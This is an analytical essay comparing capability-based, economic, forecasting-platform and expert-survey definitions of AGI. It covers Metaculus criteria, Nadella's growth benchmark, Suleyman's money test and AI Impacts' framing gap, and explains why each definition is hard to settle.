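A representative sample of adults is an easier standard than well-educated adults. Suppose adults average 100 on some test with a standard deviation of 15, and well-educated adults average 110 with a standard deviation of 13. An AI that scores 105 is above average for all adults, at about the 63rd percentile, but below average for well-educated adults, at about the 35th.

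Enterprise DNA reports that, to qualify as AGI, a system must at least match the median person in all ten faculties. Most people would not meet this standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, a person's chance of scoring at or above the median in all of them would be (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. Human abilities are related, which raises the chance. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, the chance would be one in eleven.

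When Google announced the framework, many of the tests did not exist yet, so nobody could use it to determine whether a system was AGI. Google launched a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests, to get people to build the missing tests.

### How repeatable the verdict is

Two people who separately tested GPT-5 against the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues would almost certainly both conclude that it was not AGI. Using a different average or different weights would not change that conclusion, and even generous rules about tools would leave GPT-5 with 71%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the several families of definitions it considers, the claim passed only under those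 based on task performance. It failed under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires much more than "many" tasks, even though the claim borrows their phrase "well-educated adult". Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself and says that others still need to check it.

A finding that a system has reached AGI would be much harder to reproduce than a finding that it has not. One clear failure shows that a system falls short of 100%, but a full score requires testers to agree on every item, and some items depend on taste, such as whether a voice sounds "natural and not robotic" or a paragraph shows clarity of thought. Other items depend on material that outsiders do not have, such as the two sets of pattern puzzles kept private to prevent contamination.

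Hendrycks and colleagues did not appoint anyone to settle such disagreements. They expect people to publish their own estimates and leave readers to decide whether each one is reasonable. This works well enough for tracking progress, where a few points matter little. But suppose a company announces that its model has scored 100%, and a critic who thinks the voice sounds robotic gives it 98%. Only the company's score would make the model AGI, and the definition provides no way to decide which score is right.

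## Defining AGI by its effect on the economy

An economic definition of AGI is based on what happens when people use a machine. The evidence is faster growth, automated jobs or money in a bank account, not test scores. A company and its critic could look at this evidence when they can't agree whether a machine's voice sounds robotic.

### Transformative AI

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, wanted a term for the AI that would matter most to the world, whether or not it resembled a human mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) proposed "transformative AI" for AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or an even bigger one. He intended the term to be broader than AGI. For example, an AI that greatly accelerated science but could do little else might be transformative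 without being generally intelligent.

He acknowledged that this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. AI would count if it met any one of these conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide "and/or over 50% of total world wages".
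- It was itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

The condition about jobs specifies several things that OpenAI's charter, written two years later, leaves open. It sets a limit on cost and fixes the year whose jobs count, so new kinds of work can't change the threshold. "And/or" presumably means that either measure is enough, so a machine could qualify on wages alone. But the condition concerns what AI could do, so a machine could meet it in a laboratory before the economy had changed. Karnofsky thought such a machine would probably lead to a transition on the scale he had in mind, though he noted that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

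The original wording is harder to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four definitions of the term and found it "far from obvious" what change comparable to the industrial revolution would mean. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who read the definition misunderstood it. He suspected that they had heard of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

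Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Muehlhauser added that the organization did not necessarily expect to see the full impact by then, only that AI might have made that impact more or less inevitable. An ordinary economy in 2036 would therefore not settle whether transformative AI had arrived.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, needed a numerical definition of transformative AI for a forecast she published in 2020. In Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, she describes it as AI "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Her precedent is the industrial revolution, when growth rose from about 0.1% to 1% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, so a tenfold acceleration would raise growth to about 30%.

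In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) used the same figure, defining "explosive growth" as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. He assessed how likely this was by 2100. Economists could observe such growth without examining any AI system. In a later report for Open Philanthropy, he again described AI by its ability, as AI that "could readily automate" 20% or 100% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Because the weights are fixed, a system continues to qualify even if it lowers the price of the work it does, but somebody still has to judge what it "could readily" automate.

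Karnofsky later used looser wording in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which describes "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future" and focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress. This version omits the earlier comparison with the industrial revolution, which was vague but gave historians something to measure against.

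### Growth of 10% a year

In February 2025, Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed self-awarded AGI milestones and then proposed a lower bar. "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%," he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Satya Nadella*. He argued that if AI is like the industrial revolution, it should produce that kind of growth, and most of the winners should be businesses that use AI, not technology companies.

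An economy growing at a rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Small differences in the rate add up to enormous differences in output:

| Annual growth | What the rate represents | Years to double | Output after 35 years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Nadella's figure for rich countries today | 35 | 200 |
| 3% | the world's average since 1900 | 23 | 281 |
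| 5% | Nadella's marker for rich countries | 14 | 552 |
| 10% | Nadella's benchmark for the world | 7 | 2,810 |
| 30% | the threshold of Cotra and Davidson | 2.6 | about 973,000 |

A world that grew at 15% a year would pass Nadella's test easily and fall far short of explosive growth.

Nadella gave several numbers in the same answer. Before settling on 10% for the world, he said "10%, 7%", and then spoke of the developed world growing at 5% after inflation. The 5% and 10% figures don't fit together well. If rich countries produce 60% of world output and grow at 5%, the rest would have to grow at 17.5% for the world to reach 10%.

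Nadella also didn't say whether the 10% was after inflation. If prices rise by 8% and the quantity of goods and services by 2%, the money value of output rises by just over 10%, even without AI. Growth after inflation is the natural reading, because official headline growth rates are usually adjusted for inflation. But Nadella, who said he was not an economist, seemed to think that today's 2% was the rate before inflation.

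The remark was made in conversation, but one sentence can turn it into a claim that can be settled, such as "According to the World Bank, world output after inflation will grow by at least 10% in each of three consecutive years before 2040." This version has exact wording, a threshold, a deadline, a data source and a body to judge the outcome. It doesn't mention AI, though, and a condition about AI would be much harder to add than the other details.

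### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, proposed a test for a single system. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) describes the version in his book *The Coming Wave*, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million. It has to think of an original product, plan an online business, find manufacturers and put the product on sale. Suleyman expected an AI to pass within two years, by the middle of 2025.

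He called this a "modern Turing test", but not a test for AGI. In the passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Artificial Capable Intelligence*, passing the test marks a stage between today's AI and superintelligence, in which AI can "achieve complex goals and tasks with minimal oversight".

*Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman restated his test in January 2026 and described the stage it tests for as a milestone on the way to AGI. In his post, reproduced in TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a ‘test’ for Sam Altman*, he asked, "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" This wording adds "legally" and omits the earlier version's product, manufacturers and deadline.

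Neither version specifies whether the $1 million is profit, the final balance or sales. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* treats it as profit, which would require a final balance of $1.1 million. If it means the final balance, a profit of $900,000 is enough. If it means sales, an AI could pass by selling goods for $1 million that had cost it $1.2 million.

Without a deadline, an agent could pass by putting the money in an index fund that returned 7% a year and waiting 34 years. It could also pass by luck. If 20 agents each stake everything on a gamble with a one in ten chance of paying ten times the stake, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, though none has shown any skill. A fair test would have to fix the number of attempts in advance and report the failures.

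The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis argues in Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* that AI is already passing the test. His example is Truth Terminal, an AI agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey released on social media in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. The agent began to promote a joke cryptocurrency, whose market value then rose above $800 million, and the holdings in the agent's own wallet rose to more than $1 million.

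Truth Terminal clearly failed the test as worded in 2023, because it didn't develop a product or find a manufacturer. Under the 2026 wording, people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it passed. The agent started with half the required sum but multiplied it by 20, and the gain was in the market price of its holdings, which might have fallen if it had tried to sell them.

A tester could fix these faults by giving 20 agents $100,000 each, allowing them 12 months, having an accountant audit the cash at the end, and requiring more than half of them to pass. A positive result would be good evidence of planning and persistence, though only in business. But the test would get harder as AI improved, because thousands of equally good agents opening online shops would compete away each other's profits. The $100 billion threshold in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI has the same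 weakness.

### What growth figures can't settle

Measures of the whole economy are much harder to manipulate than a single agent's bank balance, but they are slower and harder to interpret. Careful wording is enough to solve some of these problems. For example, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis normally publishes its first estimate of a quarter's gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after the quarter ends, updates it twice over the next two months, and then revises it for years. If the first estimate of annual growth is 10.1% and a later one is 9.7%, whether growth reached 10% depends on which release is used, so the criteria have to name one.

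Definitions based on economic growth also have to distinguish a temporary jump in growth from a lasting change. Official figures first showed Ireland's economy growing by 26% in 2015, mainly because multinational companies had moved assets such as patents there. Growth can also jump during a recovery. If output falls from 100 to 90 and returns to 99 the next year, it has grown by 10% but is still below where it started. Requiring several consecutive years of fast growth would exclude both cases, but it would take longer to tell whether the definition had been met.

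However a growth-based definition is worded, economists would still have to show that AI caused the growth. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year on average for about three decades after its 1978 reforms, and AI contributed almost nothing to that. Economists would have to estimate how fast the economy would have grown without AI, which they can't observe. A very high threshold, such as 30% annual growth worldwide, would help because the world economy has never grown that fast and few other explanations would be plausible. But it would also exclude an AI that doubled or tripled the growth rate.

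Growth figures may understate what AI has done because some AI services are free, and GDP is based mostly on what people pay for. Suppose households spend $1 billion a year on tax advice, then switch to an equally good free chatbot and spend the billion in restaurants. The figures may show less advice and more meals, even though people have as much advice as before. Statisticians could treat the chatbot as a cut in the price of advice, which would raise measured output, but a free service is often hard to compare with the paid one it replaced.

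Even a very large gain in one part of the economy has a limited effect on total growth, which is roughly the average of growth in each sector, weighted by the sector's size. Suppose AI transforms a fifth of the economy while the rest keeps growing at 2%. For total growth to reach 10%, that fifth would have to grow by 42% a year, since 0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 10%. If prices in those industries fell as output rose, their share of the economy could shrink, and they would have to grow even faster.

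Adoption takes time as well. Nadella said the real issue was "change management or process change", and described how a multinational company prepared forecasts before it had computers, email and spreadsheets. People sent faxes around, somebody turned them into a memo, and others filled in the numbers. A spreadsheet saves little time until the company changes that process. Robert Solow observed in 1987 that businesses were investing rapidly in computers while productivity figures remained sluggish.

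### More code, not much more software

Software is a good place to look for a gap between AI's ability and its economic effect, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed public records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's internal data and public traces of AI use to identify when each developer had adopted an AI tool. They then matched each adopter with a similar developer who had been active on the same date one year earlier, when undetected AI use was less likely.

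The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. The gains from adopting all three became smaller at each step from writing code to releasing a product:

| What the developer produces | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| lines of code | 17.3 times |
| files changed | 3.9 times |
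| commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links. People still have to review the code and manage the release, so the slow steps limit the result. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. A simplified version of their model, with one AI stage and one human stage of equal weight, shows how tight the limit is:

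Output = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the AI's contribution, H is human effort, and the exponent is (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If A and H both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%, and increasing A without limit raises it by only 26% in total.

The effect on users was smaller still. Demirer and colleagues also tracked the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply on the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

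Because the study wasn't an experiment, it could exaggerate an AI tool's effect if developers adopt the tool just when they are about to start a big project. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to two tools that don't use AI and found very small effects. The 2.8 figure for commits also averages each developer's change, so people who rarely write code count as much as full-time programmers. In the paper's example, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. With agents that work alongside the developer, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

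The figure for releases comes from far fewer people, because the researchers had to leave out the majority of developers, who had published none in the weeks before adoption. They also had no data on software that companies build for internal use, where some of the benefit may lie. The adopters in the study started using the tools no later than December 2025, so it can't show the effect of the stronger models of 2026.

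Earlier evidence shows the same pattern. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Yet AI had raised productivity by only 3.6% by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Less experienced programmers used AI for more of their code (37%, against 27% for experienced ones), but only experienced programmers became measurably more productive. The 3.6% estimate is probably out of date, because it predates most of the coding agents in the study by Demirer and colleagues.

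This gap between code and releases doesn't show that AGI has arrived without affecting the economy. Reviewing code and deciding what to release are also economically valuable work, and an AI that outperformed people at most such work should be able to do much of it. Part of the bottleneck may therefore come from what the tools can't yet do well, and part may come from companies insisting on human review out of caution or habit. The ratio of releases to code can't separate these causes, though they have opposite implications for whether AGI has arrived.

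### Hard to fake, too late to warn

Economic measures have a big advantage over benchmarks, because nobody can train a model on next year's GDP, while benchmark questions can leak and the tasks may not matter to anyone. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* recommends basing milestones on real tasks with real economic consequences, because a solution then has to work outside the test. It notes that people have been too pessimistic about when AI would master many artificial tasks, but notoriously too optimistic about self-driving cars. An economic test would have exposed that optimism, since a car that drives well in a demonstration but can't carry paying passengers adds little to output.

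Growth is also closer to what many people want to know. Figures on wages and output are more useful to a worker worried about her job, or a finance minister planning a budget, than a machine's score on a test of spatial reasoning.

A growth test can confirm AGI only years after it is built. Suppose a laboratory finishes a system in January 2030 that can do nearly all desk work. Companies take five years to reorganise around it, and world growth reaches 10% in 2035. If the criteria require three years of such growth, the test cannot be met until the figures for 2037 arrive, after the end of that year. By then the world economy is a third larger than it was in 2034. A government that waited for confirmation before preparing for job losses or misuse would have lost eight years.

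The test can also miss AGI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between forecasts of technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and Nadella's benchmark concerns only the last. If a government allowed just 500 approved organisations to use the 2030 system, growth might stay at 3%, and by his benchmark there would be no AGI. If the government later lifted the restriction, the same system could count as AGI.

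Cotra's phrase "capable of causing" avoids this, since a system could be able to speed up growth even when hardly anyone is allowed to use it. Growth of 30% that economists could trace to AI would show that AI had this ability, but growth of 3% wouldn't rule it out. Anyone who wanted to establish that AGI had not arrived would have to test the system itself.

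## How forecasting platforms and expert surveys word the AGI question

Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from volunteers, sets tests that a system must pass to count as AGI. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, gives a short definition and no test. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts to predict what a panel of experts will conclude. The central dates from these sources range from 2027 to 2116, partly because they word the question differently.

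### Metaculus' eight criteria

Metaculus has two main AGI questions. The older one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), originally had a different title. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, defines AGI as a single software system that meets four criteria, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person. It calls this "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than the one in another Metaculus question about parity between humans and machines. By March 2023 the title referred to "weakly general AI", as in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), but the four criteria were the same. The new title made the question clearer, but anyone who had quoted "Metaculus' date for AGI" before the change was quoting a forecast for what was later called weakly general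 AI.

The newer question, about the "first general AI system", has harder criteria, and only some humans need to be able to meet them. Metaculus had not resolved either question by October 2026, so the last column of the table is an assessment.

| Question | What the system must do | Likely position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize | the contest no longer runs |
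| Weakly general | score 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading | very probably met |
| Weakly general | reach the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission exam, from images of the pages | very probably met |
| Weakly general | learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | no accepted demonstration |
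| First general | pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine | no accepted demonstration |
| First general | assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent kit, from written instructions | no accepted demonstration |
| First general | average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | very probably met |
| First general | solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | unclear, as developers seldom report it |

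Both questions also require a "unified" system, which rules out a package of separate programs, one for each test. The system must be able, for example, to explain its answer to an exam problem or describe what it is doing while it plays the game.

A Winograd item asks what an ambiguous word refers to. In "The ladder didn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" is the ladder, but if "long" becomes "short", "it" is the van. According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote on social media in February 2026 that leading models had already met several of the weakly general criteria. The report is second-hand, but the claim is plausible for Winograd items and the SAT. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics up to calculus in the tests that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025.

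Even so, the SAT criterion shows how a detail can make a simple test impossible to check. The March 2023 text required the system's training data to include fewer than ten SAT exams. Companies rarely publish their training data, and data drawn from much of the internet probably includes more than ten. A model could therefore get a perfect score without outsiders knowing whether it had qualified.

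### Tests that nobody runs

The Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, has not taken place since 2019. In September 2021 Metaculus opened a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), and about a month later resolved it as ambiguous. Another Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, closed with forecasters putting the probability at 60% and was still unresolved in December 2024.

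The weakly general question requires only a test "of the type" that would win the prize, so the criterion can still be met even though the contest has ended. But somebody has to organise such a test and persuade others that it is similar enough. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this criterion the hardest of the four because it was the only one with an opponent. Nearly two years later, Jones and Bergen announced that language models had passed a Turing test, but the Metaculus question stayed open.

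A chatbot might also fail such a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. Companies train their products to admit to being AI and to refuse certain requests, so a judge could identify the machine by asking for something its rules forbid. A developer might have to build a special version with no commercial use to pass the test. The *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion might also require a special model, since few customers need one that can play a game from 1984. Meeting these two criteria now depends partly on whether developers choose to build such systems.

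A trader on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, asked about the criteria for *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. The trader wanted to know what would happen if nobody ran the Loebner test but some experts thought a system would pass. The market's creator replied that he would resolve the market to "yes" if he believed the system qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed. In that case, his own judgment and his reading of expert opinion would have replaced the test.

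Metaculus gives its judges a lot of discretion too. A direct demonstration would settle either question, but so would a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system could meet the criteria. That statement would have to be about the listed tests, whereas an announcement market pays out on any claim to have reached AGI. If people dispute whether a system qualifies for the weakly general question, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it.

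The wording of the harder Metaculus question has also changed since forecasters began answering it. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which copies the question for Manifold's own traders, has the older wording. It requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject and an average of at least 90%. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy from March 2026, keeps only the average. A system that scored 92% in 56 subjects and 40% in the last one would average (56 × 92 + 40) / 57, or about 91%, so it would meet the MMLU requirement under the newer wording but not the older one.

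The change is reasonable, because under the old rule a single subject with many errors in its answer key could have kept the question from ever resolving. But it made the target slightly easier than the one earlier forecasters were predicting. Manifold's market displays the stricter text, although it is supposed to resolve by the same criteria as Metaculus. If a system met only the newer criteria, Manifold's traders would have grounds to dispute the resolution.

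### What moved the medians

Metaculus publishes a community median for each question, the date that forecasters collectively think is as likely to be too early as too late.

| When | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
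| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The early dates for weakly general AI come from Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), and the 2070 figure comes from Sarma and colleagues. Lifeboat reports that the median date forecast in July 2023 was about 25 years earlier than the one forecast in early 2020. The question's wording hardly changed in those years, so forecasters almost certainly changed their minds about AI.

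The slip from April 2027 to August 2028 is harder to interpret. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved ten months later, but the median for the harder question moved eight months earlier. If forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI in general, both medians should have moved later.

The passage of time can explain most of the slip. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) put a 25% chance on a date before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. January passed without a resolution. Forecasters who had learned nothing else would have ruled out the dates covered by the first 25%. Half of the remaining 75% is 37.5%, so their new median would be the date by which they had previously given a 62.5% chance. That date is halfway between the old median and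 the old 75% date, or roughly November 2028, if the probability was spread evenly between them. The actual median in July 2026 was three months earlier.

So forecasters only had to notice that the question was still open, without changing their minds about AI. It could have stayed open because AI had fallen short or because nobody had run the tests, and the median doesn't show which.

Between July and October 2026 both medians moved sharply earlier, by almost a year for the easier question and almost two years for the harder one. Because they moved together, this looks like a response to news about AI. In the Metaculus list from 26 October 2026, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the date for weakly general AI would be 23 September or earlier, more than a month in the past. The rules allow a past date, because the question resolves to the day a qualifying system was first publicly described,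 even if the judges accept it much later. Old forecasts that nobody updated can't fully explain the early date, because in June, according to Metaculus, the same 25% point was still in November 2026. Some forecasters apparently think that a qualifying system may already exist, but are unsure whether anyone will demonstrate it and what the judges will accept.

In another question on the site, the median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, adjusted for inflation. These forecasters therefore seem to expect AGI to arrive at least five years before the economy meets Nadella's 10% benchmark, though this is weak evidence because only 35 people had answered.

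### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports the 2023 survey, which randomly assigned respondents a question about either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or "full automation of labor". HLMI exists when machines can, without help, do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor is reached when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

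As Aguilera Briones notes, the survey put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047 but on full automation of labor only by 2116, 69 years later. Yet the two wordings sound almost the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines could do everything a nurse does, they could presumably do nursing. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than HLMI.

This large gap in years reflects a large difference in probability. If the chance of full automation were the same every year, a median of 93 years from 2023 would imply a chance of about 16% by 2047, compared with 50% for HLMI.

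The time that businesses need to adopt new technology cannot explain the gap either. Respondents to both questions were told to consider what was feasible, ignore adoption, and set aside jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Sarma and colleagues wrongly write that the estimate for full automation requires "economic deployment" as well as capability.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. They suggest that if the two terms refer to the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently depending on how the question is worded. They also point to differences besides the definitions. Respondents in the full automation group had first predicted when machines would take over several specific occupations, and only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

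The list of occupations seems the more likely cause. Someone who has just thought about what a surgeon does has several obstacles to automation in mind, while "every task" is abstract and easy to imagine a computer doing. If so, the dates researchers gave reflect what came to mind as much as what they believe.

The results of the previous survey support this. In 2022 the medians were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation, a gap of 104 years. A year later the gap was 69 years. The researchers had surely learned something about AI from the release of ChatGPT in between, but it is hard to see what they could have learned about the relation between tasks and occupations that would justify narrowing the gap by 35 years.

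The form of the question also affects forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which HLMI had a given chance of existing, and others gave the chance that it would exist by a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition is the same.

If a survey's wording stays the same, a move in its forecast from 2060 to 2047 is good evidence that researchers expect progress to come sooner, even if neither year means much by itself. But nobody can use the surveys to settle whether AGI has arrived, because they specify no test and nobody to judge the result. Under a literal reading, HLMI would not exist if people still did a single obscure task better than any machine. AI Impacts doesn't need to resolve this problem to record opinions, but leaving it open means that nobody will ever be able to score the respondents.

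An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used "HLMI" for machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a far lower standard than the later survey's, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, so a chart that combined both surveys under one label would be misleading.

### Leaving the verdict to a future panel

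The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In its AGI question, the institute defines AGI as AI that does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Forecasters predict whether a majority of the panelists will agree that such AI exists, rather than the result of a test.

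*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the results of the institute's spring 2026 survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median forecast for the year of agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The 2050 date applies only to the 80% of cases in which the panel agrees before 2100, so the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, not 50%. This figure is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The overall chance reaches 50% in the year by which the panel has agreed in 62.5% of those cases, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That year must be later than 2050, but how much later can't be calculated from the two medians.

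The vote solves several of Metaculus' problems. Panelists can consider whatever evidence exists in 2040 or 2060, so the question doesn't depend on an Atari game or a discontinued contest. Developers can't train a model to pass a test that nobody has written yet. The panelists can also recognize when a system meets every listed criterion but is useless in practice. The question also passes the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant would know how the panelists will vote.

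But she would be answering a question about votes. "Every occupation" is as strict here as "every task" is for AI Impacts, and panelists will read it differently. Suppose a machine beats the 90th-percentile professional in 95% of the relevant occupations. On a panel of 100, 55 members think that is close enough and 45 insist on every occupation, so by the panel's vote AGI has arrived. If six of the 55 retire and people with the stricter view replace them, the vote on the same machine becomes 49 to 51 and AGI has not arrived.

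Most of today's panelists will not be voting in 2090, and nobody knows who will choose their successors or how many of them will work for AI companies. The meaning of "professional" may also change if most professionals use AI by then. A forecaster has to predict all of this as well as the progress of AI. The written definition limits how much the panel's judgments can change, but nothing forces panelists to follow it.

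The institute, or a successor, might also have to keep polling the panel for another 74 years, because the question covers any vote before 2100. The Loebner Prize, founded in 1990, lasted about 30 years. A vote is still the better choice for a question this distant, since few of today's benchmarks will be meaningful in 2050. For a question about the next two or three years, a written test leaves less room for argument.

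### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent disagreement about dates comes from different definitions and targets, such as a laboratory system or a transformed economy, but that substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same. Both claims are plausible, but the evidence for the first is weaker than it looks.

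Their most striking figure is the 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey. However, when they discuss it as a framing effect, they define HLMI with Müller and Bostrom's phrase "most human professions", which that survey did not use. The correct wording supports a different conclusion, because the two definitions then mean nearly the same thing and respondents can't have disagreed much about the target. More likely, respondents had no firm estimate and the wording pushed them toward one date or another, a problem that clearer definitions would not fix.

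Sarma and colleagues also compare surveys with forecasting platforms. The Metaculus forecast in early 2026 was about 2033, while the survey's was 2047. They think platforms probably give earlier dates because they must use concrete criteria, and a narrower target is easier to reach. This is true of some criteria, but adding criteria can also make a target harder to reach. If a system has an 80% chance of meeting each of four unrelated criteria by some year, its chance of meeting all four is only 41%. A system that could do every office job might still not meet Metaculus's criteria because nobody had tested whether it could assemble a model Ferrari. The two dates also come from different people, answering more than two years apart, so nobody can tell how much of the 14-year difference is due to the definitions.

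Metaculus' pair of questions allows a cleaner comparison, since many of the same people probably answer both. In October 2026 the medians were about three years apart. For the harder question alone, the middle half of the probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036, more than eight years. This range reflects both disagreement between forecasters and each forecaster's own uncertainty. It is much wider than the gap between the medians, which suggests that agreeing on a definition would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

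The difference in targets probably matters more. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity across US manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but the electricity example shows that a 15-year gap between an invention and its effects would not be strange.

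Their second claim, that some disagreement is real, has better support. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. It is fairly clear what would count as a solution, yet a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower. In another of the institute's projects, specialists and superforecasters debated AI risks for months and still disagreed substantially.

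Sarma and colleagues call their review a broad synthesis rather than a systematic review, and language models wrote most of the first draft. The researchers checked every citation, but some inconsistencies remain. The main text gives the Metaculus estimate as 2033, while a footnote says that estimates based on such criteria had fallen to five years from 2025, which would be 2030. The researchers also don't try to measure how much of the disagreement comes from definitions. That would require giving the same forecasters several definitions in random order, then comparing how much each person's dates changed between definitions with how much dates differed between people.

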